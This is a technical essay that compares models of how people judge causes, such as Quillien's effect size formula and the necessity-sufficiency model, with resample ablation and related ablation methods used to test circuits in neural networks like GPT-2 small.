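| Study | Averages | Effect size model, s = 0.73 | Effect size model, s = 0 | Necessity-sufficiency model, s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured balls needed | 5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Orange and purple needed | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Pinball | 8 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

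The researchers chose each model's value of s to fit these same studies, which helps every model with a free s. But a single parameter can do little to fit 18 averages, and the model without stability fits much worse in all three studies. The evidence that people imagine alternatives close to the actual event is therefore stronger than the evidence for either formula. When the researchers fitted individual answers in the orange and purple game, the two formulas did almost equally well.

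Quillien and Lucas also tested two other ways of combining likelihood with closeness to the actual world. In the first, an alternative either copies the whole actual world or redraws every variable, so worlds that differ in a single respect get no extra weight. In the second, people consider only the winning and losing worlds most similar to what happened. Neither reproduced people's ratings in the three studies when combined with Quillien's measure. The stability rule's success therefore depends on copying or redrawing each variable separately, and not only on favoring worlds close to the actual one.

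Quillien and Lucas acknowledge that the necessity-sufficiency model could fit better with different definitions of necessity and sufficiency. They used the definitions that Icard and colleagues had suggested, and found that the other suggested version of sufficiency fitted no better. All four studies asked whether the player won "because" of something. Livengood and colleagues found that people agree with such statements more readily than with statements that use "caused", so the model comparison should ideally be repeated with both wordings.

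### Where the sizes go wrong

Neither formula fits people's ratings in the casino game where either colour is enough. In the necessity-sufficiency model, the probability of blue has no effect on the strength of green, and in Quillien's formula it has too large an effect. When one ball's probability stays at 50% and the other's goes from 10% to 90%, Quillien's formula with s = 0 raises the strength of green by 0.39 if the green ball becomes more common and lowers it by 0.68 if the blue one does. With s = 0.73, the rise is 0.04 and the fall is 0.31. In people's ratings, the probability of blue mattered about half as much as that of green.

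Gill and colleagues found that abnormal inflation is stronger when the other factor is abnormal, which also bears on the choice between the models. The necessity-sufficiency model always predicts this. Quillien's model can accommodate it but doesn't predict it in advance, because the direction of the difference depends on s. If an abnormal factor has a probability of 0.1 and a normal one 0.9, then at s = 0 inflation is 0.26 when the other factor is normal and 0.20 when it is abnormal, the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found. At s = 0.73 the values are 0.25 and 0.38, which agrees with their finding.

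Gill and colleagues found no such pattern in the casino game. This somewhat favours Quillien's model, because it predicts a much smaller gap there than the necessity-sufficiency model does, and small gaps are easier to miss.

Quillien's model also can't handle cases where one cause cuts off another without help from another theory. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, his throw still correlates with the bottle breaking across alternatives, because Suzy misses in some of them. The model would therefore count Billy's throw as a cause to some degree. Quillien and Lucas assume that people rule out such factors before comparing the remaining ones, so another theory has to explain how people rule them out.

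### When one event stops another from preventing the outcome

Mike knocks against a bottle. Jack is about to catch it, but Peter bumps into Jack, and the bottle falls and spills. Philosophers call this double prevention, because Peter prevents Jack from preventing the spill. The spill wouldn't have happened without Mike or without Peter, so a simple test of necessity treats them alike. But people tend to say that Mike caused the spill and Peter didn't. Many have concluded that in such cases people think of a cause as something that produces its effect by passing on force, as Mike does when he hits the bottle and Peter doesn't.

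Quillien's model can explain the preference without appealing to force. Mike's knock makes a difference if Jack doesn't try to catch the bottle, or if Jack tries and Peter gets in the way. Peter's bump makes a difference only if Mike has knocked the bottle and Jack tries to catch it. The average effect of the bump, before standardising, is the probability of the knock times the probability that Jack tries, so it is small if people seldom imagine Jack trying.

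O'Neill and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment by Henne and Kevin O'Neill, in which 408 people watched a video with the same structure. People who had first described what happened strongly preferred the event in Mike's role as the cause. The preference was weaker among those who had first imagined the event in Peter's role not happening. The model reproduced both results, giving the events in Mike's and Peter's roles strengths of 0.89 and 0.44 for the first group and 0.78 and 0.59 for the second. The necessity-sufficiency model had already fitted these data, so they don't favor either model. But the necessity-sufficiency model fits the ratings only if people often imagined that the event in Mike's role didn't happen, while Quillien's fits only if they mostly imagined everything happening as it did. Mostly imagining what actually happened fits better with a high value of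 s.

Both models also predict, unlike the force explanation, that the more normal it is for Jack to try to catch the bottle, the more of a cause Peter should seem compared with Mike. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025). Each participant rated one person's part in the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

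In the first experiment, with 626 participants, Peter now pushes Jack on purpose. Jack is either a skilled juggler who can easily reach the bottle or a slow man who can hardly reach it. With the slow man, the average rating was 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter. With the juggler, it was 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter, so the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.09. However, a slow Jack might have missed the bottle anyway, so Peter may get a lower rating simply because the push might have made no difference.

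The second experiment had 2,086 participants and five new stories, at least one of which avoids that problem. In one such story, James tends to be tired in the afternoon after doing paperwork, and coffee prevents this. One day he orders a coffee after lunch, but a barista in a bad mood secretly gives him decaf, and he gets tired. James drinks coffee every day in one version and almost never in the other, but he orders it on this occasion in both, so only his habit differs.

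Across the five stories, when the preventing event was normal, people gave the person or event in Peter's role an average rating of 0.82 and the one in Mike's role 0.67, which reverses the usual preference. When the preventing event was abnormal, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73. The evidence for the predicted difference was strong in three stories, moderate in one and weak in the fifth, where people preferred the event in Peter's role even when the preventing event was abnormal.

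Force does not easily explain these results, since the coffee James would have drunk never did anything. Blame explains them more easily, because cheating a regular customer out of his coffee may seem worse than cheating someone who rarely drinks it. O'Neill and colleagues suggest repeating the study with neutral or physical events, which would help test the blame explanation.

Quillien's model fitted somewhat better than the necessity-sufficiency model in both experiments. In the second, its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the necessity-sufficiency model. But each model had four adjustable sampling propensities for every story, plus two parameters for converting strengths into ratings, which gives 22 free parameters for 20 averages. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model is right, though the necessity-sufficiency model's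 worse fit with the same number of parameters does count against it. Its fit to the first experiment also required people to imagine the slow man trying to catch the bottle almost as often as the juggler (0.93 against 0.96). In Quillien's model the difference was larger (0.74 against 0.95), as one would expect from the story.

### Few samples as the reason for staying close

The stability parameter describes how close people's imagined alternatives stay to the actual event, but doesn't explain why they stay close. One possible explanation starts from the idea of rewinding the world to an earlier moment and playing it forward again. If each variable has a small chance at every instant of taking a different path, the result is the formula that Lucas and Kemp use. This gives a rationale for the formula but doesn't show how people carry it out. Quillien and Lucas don't claim that people draw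 samples, and they calculated their own predictions from 500,000 simulated rounds per game, far more than anyone could simulate mentally.

*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposed that the counterfactuals people imagine stay close to what actually happened because people take few samples. The proposal uses a standard sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the ball game, a person would start from the actual draw, green and blue, and consider changing one of the balls. They would be more likely to accept the change if it led to a more probable combination, and would then continue from whichever combination they had. After thousands of steps, each combination would have come up about as often as its probability implies, whatever the starting point. After a dozen steps, many of the combinations would still resemble the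 actual draw. On this view, a short chain has a similar effect to a high s, and an endless chain corresponds to s = 0.

Rehder and colleagues compared two versions. The first moves between states of the events that people can see, and the second, the Exogenous Sampler, moves between states of the hidden conditions that determine those events. Suppose cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector only when there is no draught in the kitchen, which is the case 67% of the time. If someone cooks bacon and the detector goes off, the chance that there was no draught rises to 91%. With s = 0.5, people imagining alternatives would use a value of about 78%. A chain of 12 steps gives 73%.

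In the experiment, 47 students at New York University learned how four hormones affect each other in mice. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C usually produces D. Each student then answered 56 questions, some about mice in general and others about particular mice, such as how likely D would have been if a mouse had lacked C, or whether D was present because of A.

| Model | Average correlation with a student's answers | Share of students it fitted best |
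|---|---|---|
| Stability rule | 0.676 | 40% |
| Exogenous Sampler | 0.675 | 29% |
| Sampler over visible events | 0.612 | 10% |
| Model that ignores the actual mouse | 0.566 | 21% |

The stability rule and the Exogenous Sampler fit the data almost equally well, so the data don't show that short chains are the reason people stay close to what actually happened. They do show that a short chain could produce the pattern. The Exogenous Sampler also suggests effects on response times, or effects of time pressure. The stability rule has no implications for either, and this experiment didn't measure them. The experiment also doesn't help decide between the two measures of causal strength, because every model in it used Quillien's.

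The students' median value of s was 0.26, well below the 0.73 from the urn and pinball games. Some students gave the actual mouse almost no weight, and a few gave it a great deal. The tasks aren't directly comparable, because most of the 56 questions didn't ask about causes and the links between hormones were uncertain. Still, 0.73 may depend on those games and on averaging over many people, rather than hold for human imagination in general.

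The two best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average causal ratings, but only 0.73 with individual students' ratings. The models also made systematic errors. For a mouse with all four hormones, they underestimated how far students attributed D to A, which affects D only through B. For mice that lacked B and had C, they overestimated how likely students thought D would be without C. The models allow that B might then have been present, whereas the students seem to have assumed B would still be absent, perhaps because C has no influence on it.

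## What resample ablation does and why it was proposed

The models of human causal judgment above differ partly in their assumptions about which alternatives people imagine. In resample ablation, the alternative comes from another run of the same neural network.

### The procedure

To find out how much one component matters, a researcher goes through these steps:

1. Run the network on an input from a dataset and record the output.
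2. Draw another input at random from the same dataset, run the network on it, and store the component's activation.
3. Run the network on the first input again, but put the stored activation in place of the component's own.
4. Measure how much the output changed.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and take the average.

Write h(x) for the component's activation on input x, and N(x, v) for the network's output on x when the researcher sets that activation to v. The result is the average of

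L( N(x, h(x′)), N(x, h(x)) )

over independent random draws of x and x′, where L measures how far apart two outputs are.

Researchers also use the procedure in reverse, ablating everything they think is unimportant and checking that the behaviour remains. They usually test circuits this way. A circuit is a set of components and connections that supposedly does a task by itself, and researchers call it faithful if the network behaves much as before when only the circuit keeps its own activations.

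A related method, activation patching, often takes the replacement from one chosen prompt. Suppose a language model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom handed a pear to" and correctly continues with "Anna". The researcher changes only the names, so that Paul and Ruth go to the market and Jane hands over the pear. The two prompts share the same grammar and topic, so the experiment isolates what the component contributes about the names. A random draw from a dataset of ordinary web pages might instead come from a recipe. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use "resample ablation" for both procedures, so readers can't tell from the name alone which one a researcher followed.

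The two simpler options, zero ablation and mean ablation, use 0 or the component's average activation over the dataset, whatever the input.

### Keeping the distribution and breaking the link

The best-known argument for random draws comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. It starts from the observation that people who say a component doesn't matter almost never mean that the network makes no use of its activation at all. Replacing the activation with an enormous number would test that stronger claim. In practice, this would wreck the network's output, but it wouldn't refute what they mean.

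They usually mean that the activation carries no information about the current input that the network needs for the task. The network may still need the activation to fall in its usual range. Redwood Research therefore proposes replacing it with the activation from a randomly drawn input, which keeps the activation's distribution but breaks its link to the current input.

In an invented example, a component outputs 4 on half of the inputs and 6 on the other half. The table gives the average squared change in the network's output.

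| What the rest of the network returns | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| The distance between the activation and 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the output depends on whether the component gave 4 or 6, and all three methods detect this. Zero ablation gives the largest number, but 25 of its 26 points come from the distance between 0 and the component's average of 5. Resampling gives twice the figure for mean ablation, because the squared distance between two random draws is on average twice the variance.

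In the second row, the network returns 1 on every input, so it makes no difference whether the component outputs 4 or 6. Only resampling gives the right answer. Mean ablation inserts a 5, which the component never outputs, and the network returns 0.

Redwood Research has three objections to zero and mean ablation. First, they can put the network into a state that it never reaches by itself, as the second row illustrates. Second, they can have unpredictable effects on performance. If a network usually guesses too low, a replacement that happens to raise its guesses makes the component look harmful. Third, replacing a component's output with a constant removes variation that the network may depend on. For example, training that randomly switches components off can teach a network to use a backup whenever a component outputs zero. Zero ablation would then activate the backup and make the component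 look unimportant.

Ablating a single component is the simplest case of causal scrubbing. In general, the researcher writes down a hypothesis about which feature of the input each part of the network represents. If a component only registers whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3, its activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). The algorithm makes swaps consistent with the hypothesis throughout the network in a single run. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the algorithm replaces it with one drawn at random.

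Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. It used a scale on which 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance when the correct answers are shuffled. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72%. A hypothesis about induction, in which a language model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, recovered 35% at first and 86% after several revisions.

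One of the co-authors later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what these percentages meant, and that they couldn't say whether such hypotheses were mostly right or basically wrong. This makes the score hard to interpret, but it doesn't weaken the argument for random draws. Researchers can have a good rationale for the replacement without knowing how large an effect has to be before it counts.

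### One draw or several

A researcher may hypothesize that several of the activations feeding into a component are irrelevant. The researcher can then replace them all with activations from one other input, or draw a new input for each.

Redwood Research uses one random input for all the irrelevant activations that feed into the same component, and a new one for the next component. This is meant to keep the result from depending on how finely a researcher divides the network. If every activation had its own random input, a researcher who treats a layer of attention heads as a single unit would draw one input, while a researcher who lists its twelve heads separately would draw twelve, and they could get different results.

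The results can differ because separate draws break the links between activations as well as their links to the input. Suppose two components always agree, both outputting 1 or both outputting −1 with equal probability, and the next part of the network adds their outputs. The sum is always 2 or −2, so its variance is 4. If both activations are drawn from the same other input, the variance is still 4. If they are drawn from separate inputs, the sum is 0 half of the time and the variance falls to 2. In general, the variance of a sum is the two separate variances plus twice the covariance, and separate draws remove the covariance.

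This can make a hypothesis look better than it is. When the sum is only noise for the task, separate draws reduce the noise, and the network may do better than it would if the hypothesis's omission were corrected. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations. Separate draws can also make a hypothesis look worse than it is. If the two outputs normally cancel, drawing them separately turns a sum that was always 0 into one that is 2 or −2 half the time.

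### Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input

Redwood Research argues for one particular replacement, while Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start with a weaker requirement. They call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. Patching from a minimally altered prompt is only a partial ablation, because the altered prompt depends on the original and may contain useful information about it.

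Resampling then has no special status, and researchers need some other reason to choose between total ablations. Li and Janson suggest asking how well the network could perform without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the network: deletion, which removes information about the current input, and spoofing, which inserts information that is false or conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed. An activation from a random input does both. In the first row of the table, replacing a 4 with a 6 removes the correct value and also gives the rest of the network a wrong one.

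Since every total ablation deletes all the information about the input, Li and Janson attribute any difference in damage between them to spoofing. They therefore propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with whichever constant does the least damage on average. No total ablation can do less damage. Let g(v) be the average damage from always inserting the value v. Resampling inserts values at random, without regard to the input, so its average damage is an average of g(v) over those values. That average can't be lower than the smallest value of g, which is the damage from optimal ablation. In the first row of the table, g(4) and g(6) are both 2, so resampling gives 2, but g(5) is 1.

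Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. For the median component, optimal ablation did 17.7% as much damage as resampling, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. For a circuit with 1,000 connections, replacing all the other connections with optimal constants did 88% less damage than resampling them and 62% less than using their means.

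Optimal ablation must give the lowest figures, so these results show how much the choice of method matters but not which method is right. Better evidence comes from comparing how the methods rank components. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from patching with altered names. The correlation was 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. So on Li and Janson's view resampling exaggerates the size of effects, but it puts the components in a similar order.

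Redwood Research's first objection still applies to optimal ablation, because the best constant may be a value that the component never outputs. Resampling tests whether the network uses the link between an activation and the input, and a network given misleading information will naturally do worse than one given none. Optimal ablation is the better test of how well the network could perform without that link.

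### How much the choice changes results

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small for the task with the two names. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations, the network kept 87% of its preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated whole components, not connections. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

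Miller and colleagues also looked at tiny networks that researchers compile from a written program, so that the correct circuit is known. One network reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same on every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include it. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, and the choice of ablation partly settles that. Three automated search methods had seemed to make errors on this network and another one. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuits that resampling requires, all three were perfect.

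Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the worse of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score. They swapped some components in published circuits to make altered versions of the same size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the whole network, and checked how often it gave the same answer as the network on new prompts. For the Greater-Than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The siege began in 1745 and ended in 17", they checked whether the completed year was later than the first. The table shows how often the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts.

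| Task | Circuits compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | published and altered | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Two names | two altered | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | published and altered | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-Than | two altered | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

Resampling looks clearly best here, but the comparison favours it because the circuits also ran with resampled activations on the new prompts. Resampling still preferred the worse circuit in 13% to 24% of pairs of circuits found by four automated methods, which may be the more informative result.

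Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what they call context distortion. The components in the circuit still calculate normally, but they receive inputs from ablated components, so they may respond differently than in the intact network. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, 96 wrong preferences reversed. Because they selected these cases, the figure doesn't show what share of all the mistakes has this cause.

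*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways to find GPT-2 small's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time worked best with mean replacement, which gave an accuracy score of 0.753, compared with 0.691 for resampling and 0.603 for zero. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ranks heads conditionally, scored at least 0.941 with every replacement. For this task, which heads the researchers ablated together affected accuracy more than which replacement they used.

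The choice of replacement sometimes makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples to give sums that are one too large. When the researchers ablated a group of attention heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whether they used zero ablation, mean ablation or a replacement specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used zero ablation to compare circuits across six tasks, and their conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation. Large effects seem fairly robust to the choice of replacement, but precise scores and close rankings often change with it.

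### Effects that cancel in the average

Resample ablation ends by averaging over inputs, so a change that helps on some inputs can hide one that hurts on others. Suppose a network answers yes or no by copying a single component, says yes to half of the questions, and is right half of the time. Replacing the component's activation with its activation on a random input changes half of the answers. A quarter of the answers go from right to wrong and a quarter go from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same even though the component determines every answer.

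Li and Janson avoid this cancellation by comparing the new output with the network's original output, so that a change in either direction counts. Redwood Research usually measures how well the network predicts the correct answers, which leaves room for cancellation. It warns of a similar problem with components that work against the right answer. Some parts of a network suppress a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only lower performance, so ablating them raises it. A circuit that leaves them out may then seem to explain everything, even though it also lacks parts that help.

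A circuit can match the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found this in the task with two names, where the middle half of the faithfulness scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent.

The average also depends on whether researchers combine the prompts before or after converting to percentages. Suppose the whole network prefers the right name by 4 points on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 points on both. Adding up the points first gives the circuit 4 points to the network's 5, or 80%. Taking the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

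### What researchers use now

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, with four tasks and five models. Its evaluations pair each input with fixed altered versions instead of drawing replacements at random, so every method is tested on the same pairs. One reason for using altered inputs, close to Redwood Research's, is that components then only take values they would really produce. The pairs are fixed because the altered input largely defines the task. If the researcher swaps one of the names for a random one, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to that random one, which is different from measuring whether it produces the right name.

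The benchmark also compares replacement values for finding circuits. One search method estimates the effect of ablating each connection without running every ablation separately. On the task with two names in GPT-2 small, its circuits scored 0.03 with altered inputs, 0.29 with the mean and 0.30 with optimal ablation, where 0 is best and random circuits score 0.75. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5, the scores were much closer (0.15, 0.18 and 0.16, in the same order).

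Mueller and colleagues expected altered inputs to score best, because the evaluation also uses them. A network they trained to contain a known circuit allows a fairer comparison. In that network, the same search method identified the true connections slightly better with mean ablation (0.78) and optimal ablation (0.77) than with altered inputs (0.73), where 1 is a perfect score. This comparison doesn't include random resampling.

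Researchers still use both random draws and the older replacements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests whether a circuit is sufficient by resampling the connections outside it, while Li and Subramani's main experiments set activations to zero. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) varies the replacement for a fixed set of attention heads and measures how much the reported effect changes, without assuming that one circuit is correct regardless of method.

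## Whether resample ablation is the same sampling procedure

The ball game can be treated as a very small neural network. One component outputs 1 when the player draws green and 0 when he draws black, another does the same for blue, and the rest of the network turns the two outputs into a win or a loss. A researcher resamples the first component by replacing the player's first ball with the first ball from another round, chosen at random. That ball is green with probability p = 0.1, so it is usually black.

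Both models of human judgment include a random redraw of the factor, as resample ablation does, but their other steps differ. The shared step is why asking what would have happened with a different first ball seems to be the same procedure. The formulas for resample ablation below are calculated by applying its definition to the ball game and are not published findings.

### Four points of comparison

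| | Necessity-sufficiency model | Counterfactual effect size model | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which values change | The factor, and also the other factor when testing sufficiency | Every variable, then the factor again in a twin world | The component's activation and whatever depends on it |
| Where new values come from | Sampling propensities, which follow normality | Prior probabilities, mixed with the actual values | Frequencies in a dataset |
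| What stays as it was | The other factor, when testing necessity | Each variable, with probability s | Everything else |
| Score | Share of successful tests | Standardised average effect | Average size of the change in the output |

In the ball game, resample ablation of the first ball always keeps the player's blue ball, whereas both models of human judgment sometimes redraw it.

In terms of Quillien and Lucas's stability parameter s, resample ablation in effect uses s = 0 for the component and s = 1 for everything else. In Quillien and Lucas's games, a single value, s = 0.73, best fitted people's ratings.

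Conclusions about a network can depend on how far the alternatives stray from the actual case, as an experiment with a small image-recognition network shows. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, made smaller versions of the network and counted how often they gave the same answer as the original when both received the same swaps. Each unit that the smaller version kept had a fixed chance of taking its activation from another image. Among versions with half of the units, the best agreed with the original 99% of the time when that chance was 10%, and 69% of the time when it was 50%. A 10% chance of a swap is close to a stability of 0.9 for each unit, except that all the swapped values come from the same other image. The experiment measured how well one network imitates another, not how much a component matters.

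The scores also treat direction differently. Quillien's average counts a change as positive when the outcome moves in the same direction as the factor and negative when it moves in the opposite direction. A factor that raises the outcome in some situations and lowers it in others can therefore score close to zero. Resample ablation avoids this cancellation if the researcher compares the new output with the network's original one.

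### One player, one redrawn ball

Suppose the player drew green and blue and won, and the researcher redraws only the first ball. With probability p the new ball is also green and nothing changes. With probability 1 − p it is black, and the player loses if the green ball was necessary. On average, the redraw lowers his chance of winning by

(1 − p) × necessity strength.

When he needs both colours, the necessity strength is 1, so the green ball scores 0.9 and the blue ball 0.6. When either colour is enough, the necessity strength and both scores are 0.

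This is the first term of the formula that Icard and colleagues derived, without the second term, p times the sufficiency strength. The two procedures differ only when the imagined ball is green. In that case, resample ablation records no change, whereas a person following Icard and colleagues' algorithm redraws the second ball and checks whether the player still wins.

Without the second term, the only effect is abnormal inflation. A green ball scores higher when it is rarer, but the chance of blue isn't in the formula, so there is no supersession. In the coin and dice experiment, the coin would score 0.5 whether Alex needed a likely roll or a very unlikely one, although participants' ratings of the coin fell by more than two points. Abnormal deflation can't appear either, because every factor scores 0 when another one is enough by itself. Giving the component some stability wouldn't help,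 because it would multiply every score by 1 − s and leave the order unchanged.

Real activations rarely repeat exactly, so p needs a different meaning in a network. The closest equivalent is the share of inputs in the dataset whose activation would have preserved the outcome. An unusual activation can then score zero if it has the same effect on the rest of the network as a common one.

### Patching in the other direction

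The researcher can get the missing term by reversing the swap, inserting the component's actual activation into runs on randomly chosen other inputs. In the ball game, this is like giving a green ball to 100 players from other rounds, who keep their own second balls. On average, 40 of them win if they need both colours, and all of them win if either colour is enough. The green ball's sufficiency strength is therefore 0.4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

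A researcher could combine the two swaps to reproduce the necessity-sufficiency model exactly:

1. Draw another input at random and look at the component's activation on it.
2. If that activation differs from the actual one, insert it into the actual run. Count a success if the outcome disappears.
3. If it is the same as the actual one, insert the actual activation into a run on a further random input. Count a success if the outcome occurs.

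The green ball's share of successes is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 when the player needs both colours, and 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 when either is enough. These are the values the model gives. So the procedure needs to patch in both directions and weight them by how common the activation is.

Researchers already use both directions, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls noising and denoising. Noising starts from the normal run and inserts activations from an altered prompt, while denoising starts from the altered prompt and restores those from the normal run. Most methods for finding circuits use noising.

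Chen and colleagues describe connections between components as logic gates. An AND gate is a conjunctive structure, an OR gate is a disjunctive one, and in an ADDER gate the contributions add up. They prove that noising can find complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse. Both can find ADDER gates. The reason is the same as in the ball game. Removing one input of an OR gate changes nothing while the other is still there, so noising one input at a time finds neither. A method that removes connections one after another without restoring them will find one of the two, because the second becomes necessary once the first is gone.

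Denoising fails on AND gates because both inputs are off in the altered run, so restoring one of them doesn't turn the gate on. Similarly, a player who needs a green ball and a blue ball but drew two black ones still loses if he is handed a green ball. If the other input were sampled at random, some players would already have a blue ball, which is why the sufficiency strength in the earlier calculation was 0.4 and not 0.

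Chen and colleagues run both a noising search and a denoising search and compare the results. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER gates end up in the wrong group. Like the model of human judgment, their method combines a necessity test with a sufficiency test, but it uses them to classify connections and doesn't weight them by how normal an activation is. In the model of human judgment, that weighting produces abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation.

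### Averaging over many rounds

Researchers usually average over a dataset instead of asking about one input. In the ball game, this means choosing a round at random, redrawing its first ball, and checking whether the result changes. It changes only if the new ball differs from the old one, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and if the second ball leaves the result open. When the player needs both colours, the second ball has to be blue. When either is enough, it has to be black. The average change is therefore

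2ap(1 − p) if the player needs both colours, and 2(1 − a)p(1 − p) if either is enough.

Both formulas give the same value for p and 1 − p. If blue has a 40% chance and the player needs both colours to win, the green ball scores 0.072 whether 10% or 90% of the balls are green. This symmetry removes both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. It arises because, while someone judging a particular win starts from a green ball, the dataset also includes rounds where the player drew black, and swapping black for green counts as much as swapping green for black.

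However, the average, unlike a single player's score, depends on the chance of blue. As blue gets rarer, green's score falls in the game where the player needs both and rises in the other game. These are the directions of supersession and reverse supersession.

The average also ranks the two balls within one game as people do. When the player needs both colours, green scores 0.072 and blue 0.048, and when either is enough, green scores 0.108 and blue 0.432. In general, the rarer ball scores higher in the conjunctive game and the more common one in the disjunctive game. But the average gives the wrong result when the same ball is compared across games with different probabilities, which is the comparison the experiments use to define inflation and deflation.

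A small change to the score corrects this. Take half the mean squared change and divide it by the variance of the outcome. Because the outcome is either 0 or 1, the squared change equals the absolute change, so the top of the fraction is ap(1 − p) when the player needs both colours. Winning has probability pa and variance pa(1 − pa), so the score is

(1 − p) / (1 − pa).

When either colour is enough, the same steps give

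p / (p + a − pa).

Both formulas change with p and a in the same directions as Quillien's, so all four effects now have the right direction, including reverse supersession. The division corrects the directions because the variance changes with p even where the average change does not. With blue at 40%, if green has a 10% chance, the variance of winning is 0.038 and the green ball scores 0.94. If green has a 90% chance, the variance is 0.230 and the score is 0.16.

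In the conjunctive game, this score is nearly the same as the necessity-sufficiency model's. The model's value is higher by p²a(1 − a)/(1 − pa), which is only 0.0025 for the green ball. The gap grows as C becomes more common. As the probability of C approaches 1, the model's strength approaches a, while the resampling score and Quillien's formula both approach 0.

### Total and first-order indices

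Half the mean squared change, divided by the variance, estimates the total-order index in global sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. *sensobol* (2021), which describes a software package for this analysis, attributes the formula to a 1999 paper by Michiel Jansen.

*Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) defines this index, the total-order index, as the fraction of the output's variance that would remain if every input except one were fixed. It defines the first-order index as the fraction that would be expected to go away if that one input were fixed. For independent inputs, *Certified metamodels for sensitivity indices estimation* (2011) gives the first-order index of X for an output Y as Var(E(Y given X)) / Var(Y).

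The first of these definitions explains why resample ablation estimates a total-order index. The researcher fixes everything except one component and draws that component's value twice, once from the current input and once from another. The squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity averages twice its variance, so half that average is the variance that remains with everything else fixed. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends Jansen's formula partly because its estimate is never negative and is zero whenever the true index is zero.

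The first-order index corresponds to Quillien's model. When a factor has only two values, a straight line passes through the average outcome for each of them, so the index equals the squared correlation between the factor and the outcome. For the conjunctive game this is

a(1 − p) / (1 − pa),

which is the square of Quillien's formula with s = 0. For the disjunctive game it is p(1 − a)/(p + a − pa). The table applies all the scores to the ball game.

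| Ball and rule | One winning player | Mean absolute change | Total-order index | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, both colours needed | 0.90 | 0.072 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Blue, both colours needed | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Green, either colour enough | 0 | 0.108 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Blue, either colour enough | 0 | 0.432 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A ball's total-order index is its first-order index plus the share of the variance that comes from the two balls acting together. That share is 56% when the player needs both colours and about 9% when either colour is enough.

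A light with a switch at each end of a staircase is an extreme case. Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Flipping either one always changes the light, so each has a total-order index of 1. The position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on, so each has a first-order index of 0. Resample ablation would therefore give both switches high importance, while Quillien's model with s = 0 would give each a causal strength of zero. Even when both methods get the direction of every effect right, resample ablation measures how much the outcome varies when one factor varies and the rest stay fixed, while Quillien's formula measures how well that factor correlates with the outcome when everything varies.

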